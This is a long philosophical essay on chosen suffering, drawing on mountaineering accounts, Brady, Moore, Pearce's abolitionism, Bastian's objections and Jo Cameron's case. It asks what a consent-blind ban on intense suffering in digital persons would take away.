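# Chosen Suffering and What a Ban on Suffering Would Destroy

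## What chosen suffering is and what a ban would forbid

Chosen suffering is suffering that a person foresees and accepts as part of something they decide to do, or that they refuse to let anyone take away. Mountaineers choose to suffer, as do people who fast for religious reasons, let others pierce their skin in a ceremony, or turn down a drug that would dull their grief. Many of them say that the suffering is part of what makes these things worth doing. Abolitionists, who want technology to end all suffering, reply that suffering has no worth of its own and that people could have whatever good comes with it without suffering. The disagreement would matter a great deal if people ever wrote laws for digital persons, meaning conscious persons whose minds run on computers, because such laws could rule out all intense suffering, including suffering that a person asks for. Nobody knows of any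 existing digital persons, so the evidence has to come from humans.

In July 1985 the Polish climber Voytek Kurtyka and the Austrian Robert Schauer spent eight days on the west face of Gasherbrum IV, a 7,925-metre peak in Pakistan. Five expeditions had already failed on it, and other alpinists still call the ascent "the climb of the century", according to McDonald's *The View from the Wall*. The two men had packed food for four nights and fuel and drink for five days, but the whole trip took eleven. A storm held them for two nights at 7,800 metres on a tiny ledge of snow, where they shared one bivouac sack as avalanches swept over it. Kurtyka recalled in *The Shining Wall of Gasherbrum IV* (1986) that they went four days without food and three without drink. He plainly wanted this to stop. Visions of food tormented him, and he interrupts his account to thank the sky for clearing. He also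 called it the "most beautiful and mysterious climb" he had ever done, and he was miserable afterwards because he and Schauer had turned back just short of the summit.

An abolitionist would offer Kurtyka the same wall, partner and beauty without the thirst. A defender of the ordeal would say that removing the thirst makes it a different climb.

### Brady's definition

The philosopher Michael Brady has a slogan for his view: suffering is "unpleasantness that we mind". That is how Brady (2021), in *Precis of Suffering and Virtue*, summed up his book of 2018. The full definition has two parts, which Stonestreet (2019), in a review of *Suffering and Virtue*, quotes and explains. A person suffers when, and only when:

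1. she has an unpleasant experience, which consists of a sensation together with a desire that this sensation not be occurring; and
2. she has a further desire, active at that moment, that this unpleasant experience not be occurring.

A thirsty climber has a dry feeling in the throat and a desire to be without that feeling. Brady thinks the unpleasantness lies in the two together, not in the sensation alone. Suffering, on this account, requires a further desire to be without the unpleasant experience. A runner with a sore calf may dislike the ache, which makes it unpleasant, yet not mind having an unpleasant run, so she is in pain but not suffering. A grieving person, by contrast, can suffer badly with no bodily pain. Brady concedes that other philosophers have found puzzles in both halves of the account, but it is still useful because it identifies what the sufferer wants to be rid of.

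In chosen suffering, a person can want relief now and still endorse the undertaking that keeps relief away. On the ledge on Gasherbrum IV, Kurtyka wanted the cold and thirst to end, but his decision to go there, and his verdict on it a year later, were about the climb. A nurse on a night shift can likewise long for sleep and refuse to go home without contradicting herself. The endorsement has limits. Kurtyka and Schauer gave up what looked like an easy traverse to the summit because they were exhausted, so at some point their wish for relief (or for survival) outweighed their wish to reach the summit.

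They packed for five days, so they can't have planned on four days of hunger. They accepted a serious risk of suffering without knowing how much they would suffer. The same is true, to some degree, of most ordeals people consent to.

### Pain that people enjoy and suffering that they choose

Something can hurt without counting as suffering under this definition. Many people enjoy the burn of chilli, roller coasters or films that make them cry. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues call this benign masochism. Gilmore (2025), in *Notes to Paradox of Tragedy*, summarises their explanation in two stages. The stimulus sets off negative and positive responses at the same time, and the person then enjoys the mixture. Some distance from the threat makes this possible. With chilli, the mouth reacts as if it were injured, but the eater knows it isn't.

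A happy chilli eater doesn't want the burn to stop, so on Brady's account she isn't suffering, and a ban on suffering wouldn't forbid her meal. The two men in the storm on Gasherbrum IV were in real danger and wanted to be out of it, so they do count as suffering. Cases like the chilli show that people can come to like a painful sensation, but they don't help much in deciding whether suffering is ever worth having.

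The psychologist Paul Bloom instead distinguishes suffering that people choose from suffering that befalls them. After he wrote a newspaper article on the benefits of suffering, a woman with chronic pain sent him an angry letter asking how he dared to say that her pain had value. In his newsletter, Small Potatoes, Bloom says he replied that he had meant chosen suffering, such as training for a marathon or sadomasochistic sex, and not torture, the death of a child, the loss of a home to a tsunami, or chronic pain. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he calls unchosen suffering typically bad and says he is "a bit of a skeptic" about the idea that people grow from trauma.

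Bloom uses "suffering" much more broadly than Brady does. In the IAI interview *The pleasure of suffering*, he uses it to cover hot baths, scary films, marathon training and raising children, and he doesn't mind if others call some of these pain without suffering. His conclusions therefore don't automatically apply to suffering in Brady's sense. His main claim is that suffering, "or, more mildly, effort, struggle, concern", is intrinsic to meaningful pursuits, and that something effortless and free of risk is unlikely to be meaningful. He doubts that more suffering brings more meaning and suspects that there is a threshold instead. For example, someone out of shape might do well to train for a ten-kilometre race but probably shouldn't attempt an Ironman.

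Bloom says he was mostly interested in what people commonly regard as meaningful, which leaves open whether they are right. The milder version of his claim, about effort and concern, would be no objection to a law that forbids only intense suffering.

### Three ways for something to have value

A climber who says that the misery was "part of it" could mean several things that philosophers have names for. Something has intrinsic value if it is good "in itself" or "for its own sake" (Zimmerman and Bradley, 2025, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*). Joy is a common example, but almost nobody thinks that suffering is good in this way.

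Something has instrumental value if it leads to something else that is good. A painful medical procedure is worth having because it improves the patient's health, and a patient who could get the same benefit from a painless pill would take the pill. The Guardian's *Hedonism is overrated*, an extract from Bloom, explains that hedonists, who think people pursue only pleasure and comfort, see all voluntary suffering this way. For them, the bad night on the ledge is worth having only for what it leads to, and a sensible person would try to get the same result with less suffering.

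A thing has constitutive value when it is part of a larger good that would not be the same good without it. For example, Voytek Kurtyka, as paraphrased in Suburban Mountaineer's blog post *Voytek Kurtyka, The Great* (2016), thinks climbing is about dignity, meaning whether a person under strain can pull herself together, respect herself and still see beauty. If the good is keeping one's dignity under strain, removing the strain would remove that good. In philosophy, *A Plea for Risk* makes the same kind of claim about danger, arguing that the risks of mountaineering help to justify it.

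In Alpinist's *A Beginner's Guide to Suffering*, Brandon Blackburn reads an essay that Kurtyka wrote in 1988 as implying that the ability to block out cold, hunger and pain brings no enlightenment by itself. Coupled with competitiveness, it can make climbers egoistic and careless of others. In the state that Kurtyka prized, composure has replaced suffering. The suffering could be part of what makes that state good, because the climber rises above it, or it could just be how climbers happen to reach composure, in which case a quicker way would do.

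In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* (1903), the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore gave a test for telling a part of a good from a means to it. Both are necessary for the good, but a means is necessary only because of how nature works. If the laws of nature were different, the same good could exist without it. If a part is removed, however, what remains is no longer the thing that had the value. This matters for abolitionism because technology works on causes. If suffering is a means to composure or friendship, sufficiently advanced technology might produce these directly. But having something to endure is part of endurance, so no technology could produce endurance without it.

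Moore is better known for a principle in the same chapter, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. His example is someone contemplating a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness by itself is often worth little, but awareness of something beautiful is worth a great deal. Moore calls such wholes organic. He thought it at least possible that adding a bad thing to a good whole could make the whole better, even though the bad part would stay just as bad. On his view, then, suffering with "constitutive value" strictly has no value of its own, but is part of something that does.

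A defender of ordeals might think that this settles things in her favour. Moore didn't. In a later chapter, *The Ideal*, he separates the value that a thing has *as a whole*, which arises only from the combination, from its value *on the whole*, which is the combination's value plus the values of all the parts:

value on the whole = value as a whole + sum of the values of the parts

Moore says that courage and compassion are admirable and that both require the thought of something bad. But the thought may be enough, since King Lear's sufferings are imaginary and the audience's response to them is still a great good. Moore grants that compassion for real suffering is better, as a whole, than compassion for imagined suffering, but he judges that the harm of the real suffering always outweighs the value it adds, so the total is negative. Where an evil already exists, he thinks it is good that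 someone should bear it well. On this reasoning, Moore could admire Kurtyka's conduct in the storm and still see no reason to seek out a storm.

The weak point is the word "always". Moore accepts that an evil could in principle be a necessary part of the greatest good. He doesn't prove that the amounts of good and evil never make it one, but only judges that there is no reason to think they do. Kurtyka's "most beautiful" climb is at least some reason to think so. Heathwood notes in *Organic Unities* (2013) that the simplest view is that a life is worth the sum of its days, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's principle of organic unities. Without that principle, a defender of ordeals would need another way to explain how a bad part can belong to a better whole.

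### What the absolute ban forbids

The absolute ban is a permanent prohibition on intense suffering in digital minds, with no exception for consent. It is narrower than a ban on all suffering because it may still allow moderate pain, hard effort, boredom and ordinary sorrow, whereas the abolitionist David Pearce would replace even those with degrees of pleasure. Nobody has a sharp line between moderate and intense suffering, but some cases are clear. The ban would allow a stiff back after a night in a tent but forbid three days at high altitude with nothing to drink.

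The ban is hard to judge because it makes no exception for consent. A law with that exception would already forbid torturing a digital person, so the horrors on Bloom's list of unchosen suffering don't directly support the stricter version (unless some consent is fake or forced, which is a real worry). Under the stricter version, a digital person who has read Kurtyka and knows what the climb involves could never attempt something like it, even if they wanted to.

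Brady's definition also allows a way around the ban. Stonestreet likes that, under it, relief can come from ending either the sensation or the desire not to have it. An engineer who could edit a digital mind might leave the climber's cold and thirst unchanged and delete the desire to be without them, so that there was no suffering for the ban to forbid. But the climber would probably no longer be enduring anything, since endurance seems to require wanting to get away from something.

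### Counting the cost

Suppose that one could remove the suffering from an ordeal and keep everything else. Would the good still be there? This is the substitution question, and the cost of a ban depends on the answer:

cost of the ban = value of the ordeal − value of the best permitted substitute

In an invented example, an ordeal has goods worth 100 and suffering that counts for 40 against it, so it is worth 60 overall. The ban forbids the ordeal, and the person does the next best thing instead.

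| | Goods | Suffering | Net value | Cost of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ordeal | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| A close substitute | 85 | 5 | 80 | −20 (a gain) |
| A poor substitute | 40 | 5 | 35 | 25 |

With the close substitute, the person loses some of what she cared about but still comes out 20 ahead, while the poor one leaves her 25 worse off. If the substitute still involves suffering of 5, it breaks even with the ordeal when it keeps goods of 65. The amount of suffering in the ordeal matters just as much. If it rises from 40 to 70, the ordeal is worth only 30, and even the poor substitute is better. The ordeal also has to be compared with the *best* permitted substitute. A dull imitation of a climb doesn't count against a ban if a better imitation is available, or if the person would get more out of learning the cello.

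Moore's distinction helps explain why substitutes could differ so much. Suppose 35 of the ordeal's 100 units of value come from things that would be good on any outing, such as the view and the company, and the other 65 arise only when these are combined with hardship. The close substitute keeps 50 of those 65, because hard but bearable effort is enough to produce most of them. The poor substitute keeps 5. An abolitionist and a climber could disagree only about how many of the 65 a substitute would keep.

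Some people will reject the sum altogether. Anyone who believes that no amount of good can make up for intense suffering will refuse to subtract 40 from 100, and will favour the ban even if every substitute is poor. Others will say that beauty, friendship and thirst have no common unit, so "100" and "40" measure nothing. Moore's objection is milder. He accepts a total as long as it includes what the combination adds to the separate values of the parts.

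Another objection comes from moral views on which we should respect some goods, not just promote them. Thomas Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) describes views on which it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five, because the duty not to destroy life is separate from the duty to preserve it, and stronger. If a person's authority over her own life is a good of this kind, a ban could wrong the climber even in the case where it leaves her 20 better off. Treating that authority as such a good would need a separate argument, since it isn't obvious that choosing an ordeal deserves the same protection as being alive.

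## The proposal to abolish suffering, and people who already feel little of it

The British philosopher David Pearce published a manifesto called *The Hedonistic Imperative* on the web in 1995. It predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will remove all unpleasant experience, including everyday discontent, from the living world over "the next thousand years or so". Pearce has since spoken of a few centuries. On a ledge on Gasherbrum IV, Voytek Kurtyka wanted the cold and thirst to stop. In the world Pearce proposes, a climber would feel marvellous both at base camp and on that ledge, but less so on the ledge, and the difference would prompt him to get down.

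### What Pearce proposes

Pearce doesn't think better circumstances could abolish suffering, because he believes each person has a hedonic set-point, a partly inherited level of mood to which she returns after good or bad luck. Psychologists call this return the hedonic treadmill. *The End of Suffering* (Power, 2006) quotes him as saying that people with our genes would still suffer in a recreated Garden of Eden. He therefore wants to raise the set-point.

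In *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), a conversation with the interviewer Ludwig Raal, Pearce considers three ways to abolish suffering. Electrodes in the brain's reward system can work without losing their effect, but rats that control the current press the lever until they collapse. Better mood drugs would help, though he regards them as a stopgap. He prefers to edit genes so that children start life with a higher set-point for happiness.

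Pearce doesn't want uniform bliss because, as the rats show, an animal that feels equally good whatever happens has no reason to eat. He proposes what he calls information-sensitive gradients of well-being, in which mood still rises and falls with events but never drops below neutral. As a rough sketch, he puts the present human range at −10 to +10, where zero is neutral, and imagines a future range of +70 to +100. Someone in this future who touched a hot stove might drop from +95 to +72 and pull her hand away. If a publisher turned down her novel, she might spend a week at +75 and then rewrite it. On this view, the difference between two states guides behaviour, and neither state has to be bad.

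Disappointment would therefore keep its function and lose its sting. In Pearce (2019), *The Imperative To Abolish Suffering*, he describes replacing it with dips in a well-being that never stops being "awesome". He also expects people to keep their characters. An interview for the manifesto's thirtieth anniversary, which shares its title, *The Hedonistic Imperative* by Pearce and Joy (2025), has him explain that a higher set-point needn't change anyone's values, relationships or preferences. A climber could go on preferring mountains to beaches. (He then admits that this is the "homely story" he tells conservative audiences, and that he really expects life to change beyond our imagination.)

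Critics often say that meaning matters more than happiness, and Pearce answers that "the engine of meaning is pleasure". He argues that depression drains life of meaning, and that the more intensely pleasurable an experience is, the more meaningful it seems. The claim about depression is hard to dispute, but the claim about pleasure doesn't follow from it. Something can be necessary without more of it always helping, as with sleep. An experience can also seem meaningful without being so. A drug might make a person feel that staring at a wall was the most significant thing she had ever done, and most of us would think she was wrong.

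### What would happen to suffering that people choose

Pearce often writes that technology should end *involuntary* suffering. Readers can easily miss the adjective, and in 2019 he took the blame, admitting that he doesn't always spell it out. He predicts that all suffering will eventually disappear without coercion, and he says nobody will force happiness on a person who wants the "right" to be sad. According to an updated manifesto under his name (Pearce, 2026), nothing in the programme prohibits "challenge, effort, and voluntary hardship". The manifesto deserves less weight than the interviews because it departs from them on whether computers can suffer. It leaves the question open, whereas in both 2025 interviews Pearce argued that ordinary digital computers can't support unified conscious minds. If he is right, there will be no digital persons on such machines for a ban to protect, though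 he concedes that being wrong would transform his project.

So Kurtyka would be allowed to suffer, but he might not be able to. In the same 2019 interview, Pearce hopes to surround every state below zero with "multiple, fail-safe barriers to access", and a barrier that a determined volunteer can get past isn't fail-safe. The same problem arises if a woman's parents edited her genes before birth so that she can't suffer. Nobody has coerced her, and no law stops her from climbing, but she can't choose an ordeal in the sense that Kurtyka did. The "voluntary hardship" left to her would be effort and danger that she experiences as pleasant.

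Pearce has little sympathy for people who would refuse. In Pearce and Joy, he imagines that the last unpleasant experience on Earth might occur among holdouts on a reservation, whom he describes as victims of a personality disorder or an ideology, though he calls the scenario fanciful. But refusal might not be rare. Power reports a BBC poll in which 72 per cent said they wouldn't take a legal drug that made them happy, even if it had no side effects.

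*Objections to bioethical abolitionism from a non-hedonistic perspective*, an anonymous critique that Pearce hosts on his website, suggests that the word "involuntary" is mainly tactical. It quotes him as arguing that compulsion isn't a truly utilitarian policy, because even a hint of it distresses people and so sabotages the project. This argument would no longer protect dissenters if a later, happier generation stopped minding compulsion. Anyone who wanted a firmer guarantee would have to value a person's say over her own life for some other reason.

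The critique proposes "Abolitionism light", which would end unbearable suffering and despair but let people keep other suffering if they want it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly suggested removing only the destructive kinds of pain. Whether Abolitionism light would have stopped Kurtyka depends on whether "unbearable" can describe suffering that he managed to endure.

Pearce's favourite thought experiment runs into the same difficulty. He asks whether, if we met a civilisation of aliens who felt only gradients of bliss, we would urge them to bring suffering back. He doubts that more than a tiny fraction of people would, and concludes that we cling to suffering because we are used to it. This is a very good argument against imposing suffering on a whole population. But if one of the aliens asked the others to let her spend a week properly cold and thirsty on a mountain, to find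 out whether she could get through it, it is much less obvious that they should refuse.

### Suffering-focused ethics

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he thinks reducing suffering is all that ultimately matters morally. Philosophers use the term suffering-focused ethics for all views that give suffering special priority, including those that don't go that far. Jamie Mayerfeld, who wrote *Suffering and Moral Responsibility*, and the philosopher Magnus Vinding both hold suffering-focused views.

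People in this family can agree that suffering is often useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who isn't a negative utilitarian, tells Power both that "there is something bad about all suffering" and that much of it has an "important instrumental function". For example, a child learns about stoves from being burned. On this view, we have a reason to put up with pain while nothing better serves its purpose, and no reason to regret losing it once something does. The view rules out suffering that is good in itself, but a bad thing could still be part of a good whole, as the earlier discussion of Moore showed.

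Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* describes views on which a good life consists only in the absence of bad things. On such a view, being healthy means avoiding the harm of illness and adds nothing beyond that. The bad things can include a lack of autonomy, so someone who held such a view could believe that no pleasure ever makes up for agony and still think that an absolute ban on suffering would harm the people whose choices it overrode.

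Vinding's own principle, which he calls sympathy for intense suffering, counts more heavily against ordeals. When a person in agony judges that no amount of happiness could outweigh her suffering, Vinding thinks we should side with her judgement, even if it lasts only a moment, and put preventing such moments above everything else. He gives the example of Dax Cowart, an American who suffered burns over two thirds of his skin in 1973, when he was 25. Cowart repeatedly said he wanted to die, but doctors treated him by force for ten months. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life, but he still wished he had been killed rather than treated.

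Vinding separates suffering of this kind from intense suffering that the sufferer *doesn't* judge to be beyond compensation, and most ordeals presumably belong with the latter. But a climber might think for one minute in a storm that nothing could be worth this, and then be glad of the climb for forty years. Vinding's principle gives priority to the judgment made in that minute. A defender of the climb will ask why it should count for more than the judgment held for forty years, particularly as exhausted and frightened people often judge badly. Vinding could reply that the climber, once safe and comfortable, has forgotten what the minute was like.

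Cowart's case doesn't decide between them, because he gave the same verdict during his agony and long after it. But his doctors overruled him about his own suffering for the sake of his later happiness. Someone who finds that shocking may also be reluctant to let a law overrule the climber.

### The objections of Brock Bastian

The psychologist Brock Bastian criticised Pearce in a 2018 book, and the two debated in writing in March 2020 in *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020). Their views are closer than one might expect, since Bastian answers the title question with "of course". But he doubts that abolishing suffering is possible, and he thinks the results would disappoint us.

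His first worry is safety. Pain, panic and fear keep people from touching hot stoves, walking into traffic and trusting sociopaths. Bastian argues that a drop in pleasure couldn't replace them, because it would only make a person less keen to approach a reward, whereas sudden pain makes her get away from a threat. Pearce replies that a small minority of people already feel mostly or only varying degrees of well-being, and that they function very well. Bostrom thinks some other system would have to make us pull our hand off a hot stove. We already have part of that system, since the spinal cord starts to pull the hand back before the person feels any pain, but a reflex won't keep someone off a broken ankle for six weeks.

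Brady's definition of suffering raises a deeper problem for painless alarms. A dip works as an alarm only if the woman at the stove urgently wants to get out of it. But an experience she wants so badly to stop looks like suffering, even if Pearce has labelled it +72. Pearce could answer that she doesn't want the feeling gone but merely prefers +95, as a guest might leave a good party for a better one. He may be right, but people tend not to act urgently on that kind of preference. Bastian comes close to this point at the end of the debate, when he suggests that low levels of bliss "might feel quite uncomfortable indeed". Pearce's defence is that the neutral point is an objective feature of experience and doesn't move when the range does. If that is right, his proposal still requires minds far above neutral to react to a burn as fast as ours do.

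Bastian's next objection, in *The Other Side of Happiness* (2018), is that we adapt to pleasure. A lifetime in a luxury resort would soon stop being pleasant, much as a hot bath does once we are used to it. This is true of resorts, which is why Pearce proposes editing genes instead. People with very high set-points stay in a good mood even though they take it for granted. The remaining objection is practical. Engineers would have to change the brain's tendency to adapt, along with the fight-or-flight response and any biases that come with permanent cheerfulness, and Bastian doubts that they can. He may well be right, but being unable to abolish suffering would not give us a reason to want it.

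The book also appeals to the paradox of hedonism, the old idea that people who aim directly at happiness tend to miss it. Bastian cites work by Jonathan Schooler and colleagues suggesting that people who keep checking whether they are happy yet notice that they aren't, and the disappointment makes them less happy. This is a good warning for people who chase happiness, but someone born with a raised set-point wouldn't have to chase it.

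Bastian's argument from contrast is stronger. A hot spa feels better after a freezing pool than after a lukewarm bath, and it is hard to be grateful for something if we can't imagine being without it. Pearce replies that people with lifelong depression suffer horribly without any happiness to compare it with, so happiness shouldn't need misery either. Anyone who wants contrast could have it between +70 and +100 on his scale, a range of 30 points compared with our current 20.

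The example of depression is evidence against the claim that pleasure is impossible without pain, but not against the milder claim that pain makes the pleasure afterwards more intense, which is the claim that matters for ordeals. Kurtyka's first drink after three days without one must have felt extraordinarily good. Pearce has to hope that a rise from +70 to +100 would feel at least as good, and nobody can currently know whether it would.

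Bastian also draws on research about memory. Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman showed volunteers twelve pleasant or unpleasant film clips that lasted either 30 or 90 seconds. The volunteers rated their feelings from moment to moment, then rated each clip overall. Their peak and final feelings best predicted the overall rating, and the length of the clip didn't matter. Bastian infers that intense lows, as well as highs, help to give life meaning. The study is also a reason to be careful with what people say about ordeals afterwards. If length counts for so little in memory, a mountaineer may judge an eleven-day trip by its best view and the first meal after it, and sincerely call it worthwhile even though he wanted to be elsewhere for most of it.

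Bastian also denies that pleasure and pain are as objective as Pearce thinks. During the Second World War, Henry Beecher noticed that many badly wounded soldiers reported no pain, which Bastian explains by saying that a wound meant going home. These cases show that the same injury can feel very different depending on what it means to the injured person. Pearce can accept this, because his claim is about the feeling a person has, not the injury that caused it.

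In his last turn Bastian asks how anyone could have a sense of achievement "in a world where nothing was hard and everything was easy". Pearce didn't reply because the debate ended there, but years earlier he had told Power that our descendants might be blissful "high-achievers" who got far more done than we do. He could also deny that everything would be easy. A mathematical proof is hard because most attempts at it fail, and it would be just as hard for a cheerful mathematician. Theories of achievement disagree about how much difficulty or effort achievement takes, but neither difficulty nor effort is suffering. Pearce would have more trouble with endurance, since people who never badly wanted to stop would have no occasion for it.

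Bruce Charlton, an evolutionary psychiatrist, raised a different worry about achievement with Power. He thought a society that made its citizens perfectly happy would lose out to one that kept them a little less happy and much more driven. Pearce answered that happiness makes people assertive and low mood makes them submissive. Charlton granted that happy people are often driven, but he still expected the society that sacrificed happiness to win. If he is right, abolition might not last, even if it is desirable.

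### The analogy with childbirth

Pearce's best historical argument is about anaesthesia, which some people opposed when painless surgery arrived in the mid-nineteenth century. Power writes that Zurich outlawed it on the grounds that pain was an intended punishment for original sin, and that the American obstetrician Charles Meigs considered labour pains a "desirable" sign of the life force. Pearce grants that many mothers have found meaning in the agony of giving birth, but he says we wouldn't now argue that childbirth loses its meaning without the agony.

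Bastian agrees about childbirth and says surgery without pain relief horrifies him. He objects to going from relieving acute or chronic pain to removing our ability to feel any pain. He also worries that the ideal of a painless life devalues painful experiences and makes it harder for people to learn from loss and failure. Pearce accepts that one shouldn't comfort a traumatised person with talk of blissful descendants, but he sees this as a matter of tact.

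The analogy shows that people can be badly wrong about whether suffering is essential to a good. Generations of mothers and doctors thought the pain was part of what made birth meaningful, but it turned out that a woman could have the baby, the love and the sense of a life-changing day without it. An abolitionist can reasonably ask climbers how they know they aren't making the same mistake. A climber can answer that the main point of labour is the child, who is the same with or without an epidural, whereas the way up is a large part of the point of climbing, and Kurtyka would miss it if he took a helicopter to the summit.

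Women can also turn down anaesthesia in childbirth, a point Pearce doesn't dwell on. Some do because they want to experience the birth without drugs, and the pain they accept is chosen suffering. Medicine made pain in childbirth optional for many women without forbidding it, so its history supports Pearce's case against involuntary suffering but not a ban that ignores consent.

### Paracetamol and pleasure

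In his book, Bastian argues that pain and pleasure are linked in the body, so a treatment that dulls one will also dull the other. His evidence is two experimental studies from Ohio State University, which Durso and colleagues published in 2015.

Across the two studies, 167 students took either 1,000 milligrams of paracetamol or a placebo and waited an hour for the drug to work. They then rated forty pictures, ranging from extremely unpleasant to extremely pleasant, on a scale from −5 to +5. They went through the pictures again and rated how much emotion they felt, from 0 to 10. In one of the studies they also judged how much blue each picture contained. Bastian reports that the students on paracetamol gave less extreme ratings to both pleasant and unpleasant pictures, and that the difference was greater for the more extreme pictures. The two groups didn't differ in their judgements of blue,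 which suggests that the drug hadn't simply made people avoid the ends of any scale they were given.

Bastian concludes that when we reduce pain we are "just as likely" to reduce pleasure, which goes well beyond the result. He gives the direction of the differences but not their size, and ending agony might be well worth a small loss of delight in photographs. Looking at a pleasant picture in a laboratory is also very different from falling in love or reaching a summit. The two studies came from one research group and would need independent replication before anyone relied heavily on them.

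Even if paracetamol reliably dulled both good and bad feelings by a large amount, that wouldn't refute Pearce, because he proposes genetic edits that would raise the whole range of feeling rather than narrow it. But if a common painkiller can unintentionally dull pleasure, a permanent change to the genes for pain might do so too, so it helps to look at people born with such changes.

### People who feel little pain or anxiety

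In Pearce and Joy, Pearce himself says that scientists should study Jo Cameron and others with very high set-points, partly to find the "non-obvious pitfalls" of being happy by nature.

Cameron is a retired Scottish teacher who learned only in her sixties how unusual she was. She needed hardly any pain relief after a hand operation that most patients find very painful, and her anaesthetist referred her to geneticists. Habib and colleagues described her case in 2019. She has two genetic changes that weaken FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. The body makes anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. In 2023, Mikaeili and colleagues showed how the rarer of the two changes, a missing stretch of DNA close to the FAAH gene, reduces that gene's activity.

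She feels little anxiety or fear as well as little pain. She also has a family and had a career, so people probably don't need to be capable of ordinary anxiety to love their children or do a demanding job. But she is forgetful, she has burned herself and noticed only when she smelled it, and arthritis had badly damaged her hip before she knew anything was wrong. In interviews she has described herself as happy, and has said she would have welcomed some warning about the hip.

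Pearce calls Cameron the "proof of concept" for abolition and claims that she isn't impaired by any functional measure. Her hip problem shows that this claim is too strong, and Bastian could fairly cite it to support his point about alarms. But Cameron lost much of the usual alarm without gaining a replacement, which Pearce wants to provide. Cameron's injuries show that the replacement would have to work well, but they don't show that it is impossible.

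People born unable to feel any pain show much more clearly why we need an alarm. In one form of this very rare condition, the nerves that detect injury lack a working sodium channel, so they can't pass the signal on. Small children with the condition bite their tongues and lips badly, burn themselves, and walk on broken bones. Their joints wear out early because they feel no pain that would make them rest. Parents have to check them for injuries that another child would cry about, and some of these children die young.

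People who are insensitive to pain can still suffer from loneliness, fear and grief, and a child who spends months in plaster has many reasons to be miserable. Cameron is a better test of what life without suffering would be like because she has low anxiety as well as low sensitivity to pain, but she is only one person.

A single case can show that a good life with Cameron's genes is possible, but not how likely it is. If only one in five people with her genes had a good life, there would still be a one in five chance that the first one we met was doing fine. Geneticists met Cameron because she had reached her sixties and needed surgery, so she wasn't chosen at random. Someone with the same genes who had died in childhood of an unnoticed injury would probably never have come to their attention.

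Cameron also lives among people who feel pain, and they put guards on machines, write safety rules and tell her when she is bleeding. A whole population like her would have to keep up those precautions without the experiences that led people to invent them. Neither she nor the rest of us can compare her life with an ordinary one from experience, because each of us has lived only one kind.

She can't tell us much about chosen suffering, because she can hardly choose to suffer. If she had spent those two nights in the storm on Gasherbrum IV, the avalanches would have been just as dangerous and the summit just as far away. But she might not have minded very much, so although she would have survived what Kurtyka survived, it is doubtful whether she would have endured it.

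## Why mountaineers accept misery

Unlike Jo Cameron, most mountaineers mind the misery of an expedition a great deal, and their books are full of it. In *Because It Is There*, the behavioural economist George Loewenstein (1999) used those books to challenge his fellow economists' tendency to explain what people do by what they get to consume. There is very little to consume on a mountain, and according to Cole (2013), in *What Mountaineering Can Tell Us About Human Motivations*, Loewenstein found "unrelenting misery" there instead, including extreme cold, exhaustion, hunger, altitude sickness and a constant risk of frostbite and death.

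Climbers don't get much excitement in return for their misery. *The motives for participation in high-risk sport* (Barlow, 2012) quotes Loewenstein's remark that they spend most of their time on "mind-bogglingly monotonous activities", along with Jon Krakauer's description of climbing the Lhotse face on Everest. Krakauer took two burning breaths for each step, and after three hours he was still measuring his progress in inches. Comradeship doesn't obviously make up for the misery either. Loewenstein noticed that older climbing books often praise comradeship, while recent ones describe loneliness and sometimes friends who became enemies. He suspected that modern climbers were just more honest.

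A hedonist can still say that the pleasure comes later, since eleven bad days might lead to forty years of good memories. Loewenstein agrees that memory matters, but he thinks it misleads people. Some climbers noticed that their memory of a trip changed almost the moment they reached the summit, and they went on climbing even though they knew the new memory was inaccurate. He also describes an empathy gap, in which a warm, well-fed person can hardly imagine how hunger or altitude sickness will feel. This gives some support to Magnus Vinding's worry about climbers who endorse their agony while they are comfortable.

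Climbers care about having really been there, which is a better objection to hedonism than the inaccuracy of their memories, since a false memory can be very pleasant. If a clinic offered to implant the memory of a hard winter ascent, with no trip and no frostbite, I doubt many of them would feel they had got what they wanted.

Climbing books also overrepresent misery, because accounts of pleasant weekends on easy ridges rarely get published. In *A Plea for Risk*, the philosophers Philip Ebert and Simon Robertson borrow Nick Colton's distinction between "conquerors", who want the summit, and "connoisseurs", who choose safer routes for the movement and the scenery. Most mountaineers alternate between the two. Loewenstein's evidence is mainly about conquerors, so it doesn't show how miserable mountaineering usually is. It does show that some people go back to something they know to be miserable,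 and he offers four motives to explain why.

### Loewenstein's four motives

One motive is self-signalling. People do some things partly to learn something good about themselves, and mountaineering suits this because a climber can't easily fake it. If she only wanted prestige, it would be enough to lie to her friends about reaching the summit, but she can't learn anything good about herself from a climb she knows she didn't finish.

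A small invented calculation shows what makes a climb informative. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is the sort of person who keeps going under strain. On a brutal route, 80 per cent of people like that finish, and so do 20 per cent of everyone else. If she finishes, the chance that she is one of them rises to

0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80 per cent.

On a guided walk in good weather, the figures might be 95 and 90 per cent, and finishing would move her estimate only from 50 to 51. The news comes from the gap between the two groups. Suffering can produce such a gap, but other things can too. If she wants to know whether she is skilful, a hard stretch of rock will tell her, and if she wants to know whether she stays calm in danger, an exposed ridge on a warm day will do. She needs to suffer only if the question is whether she can bear suffering. (Even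 then the news is a bit less good if she suspects that she kept going in order to think well of herself.)

Of these motives, goal completion depends least on suffering. People hate to abandon a goal once they have set it, and Loewenstein thinks we use goals to resist our preference for whatever is pleasant right now. On a mountain this can turn into summit fever, where climbers continue past their agreed turnaround time although they know it could kill them. In APS Observer's *Mountainous Memoirs*, Loewenstein recalls a 1986 holiday in the Canadian Rockies when the weather had ruined climb after climb. One morning everyone else in the hut looked outside and went down, but he was so frustrated that he insisted on going up Mount Assiniboine with his wife, and by his own account he almost killed her.

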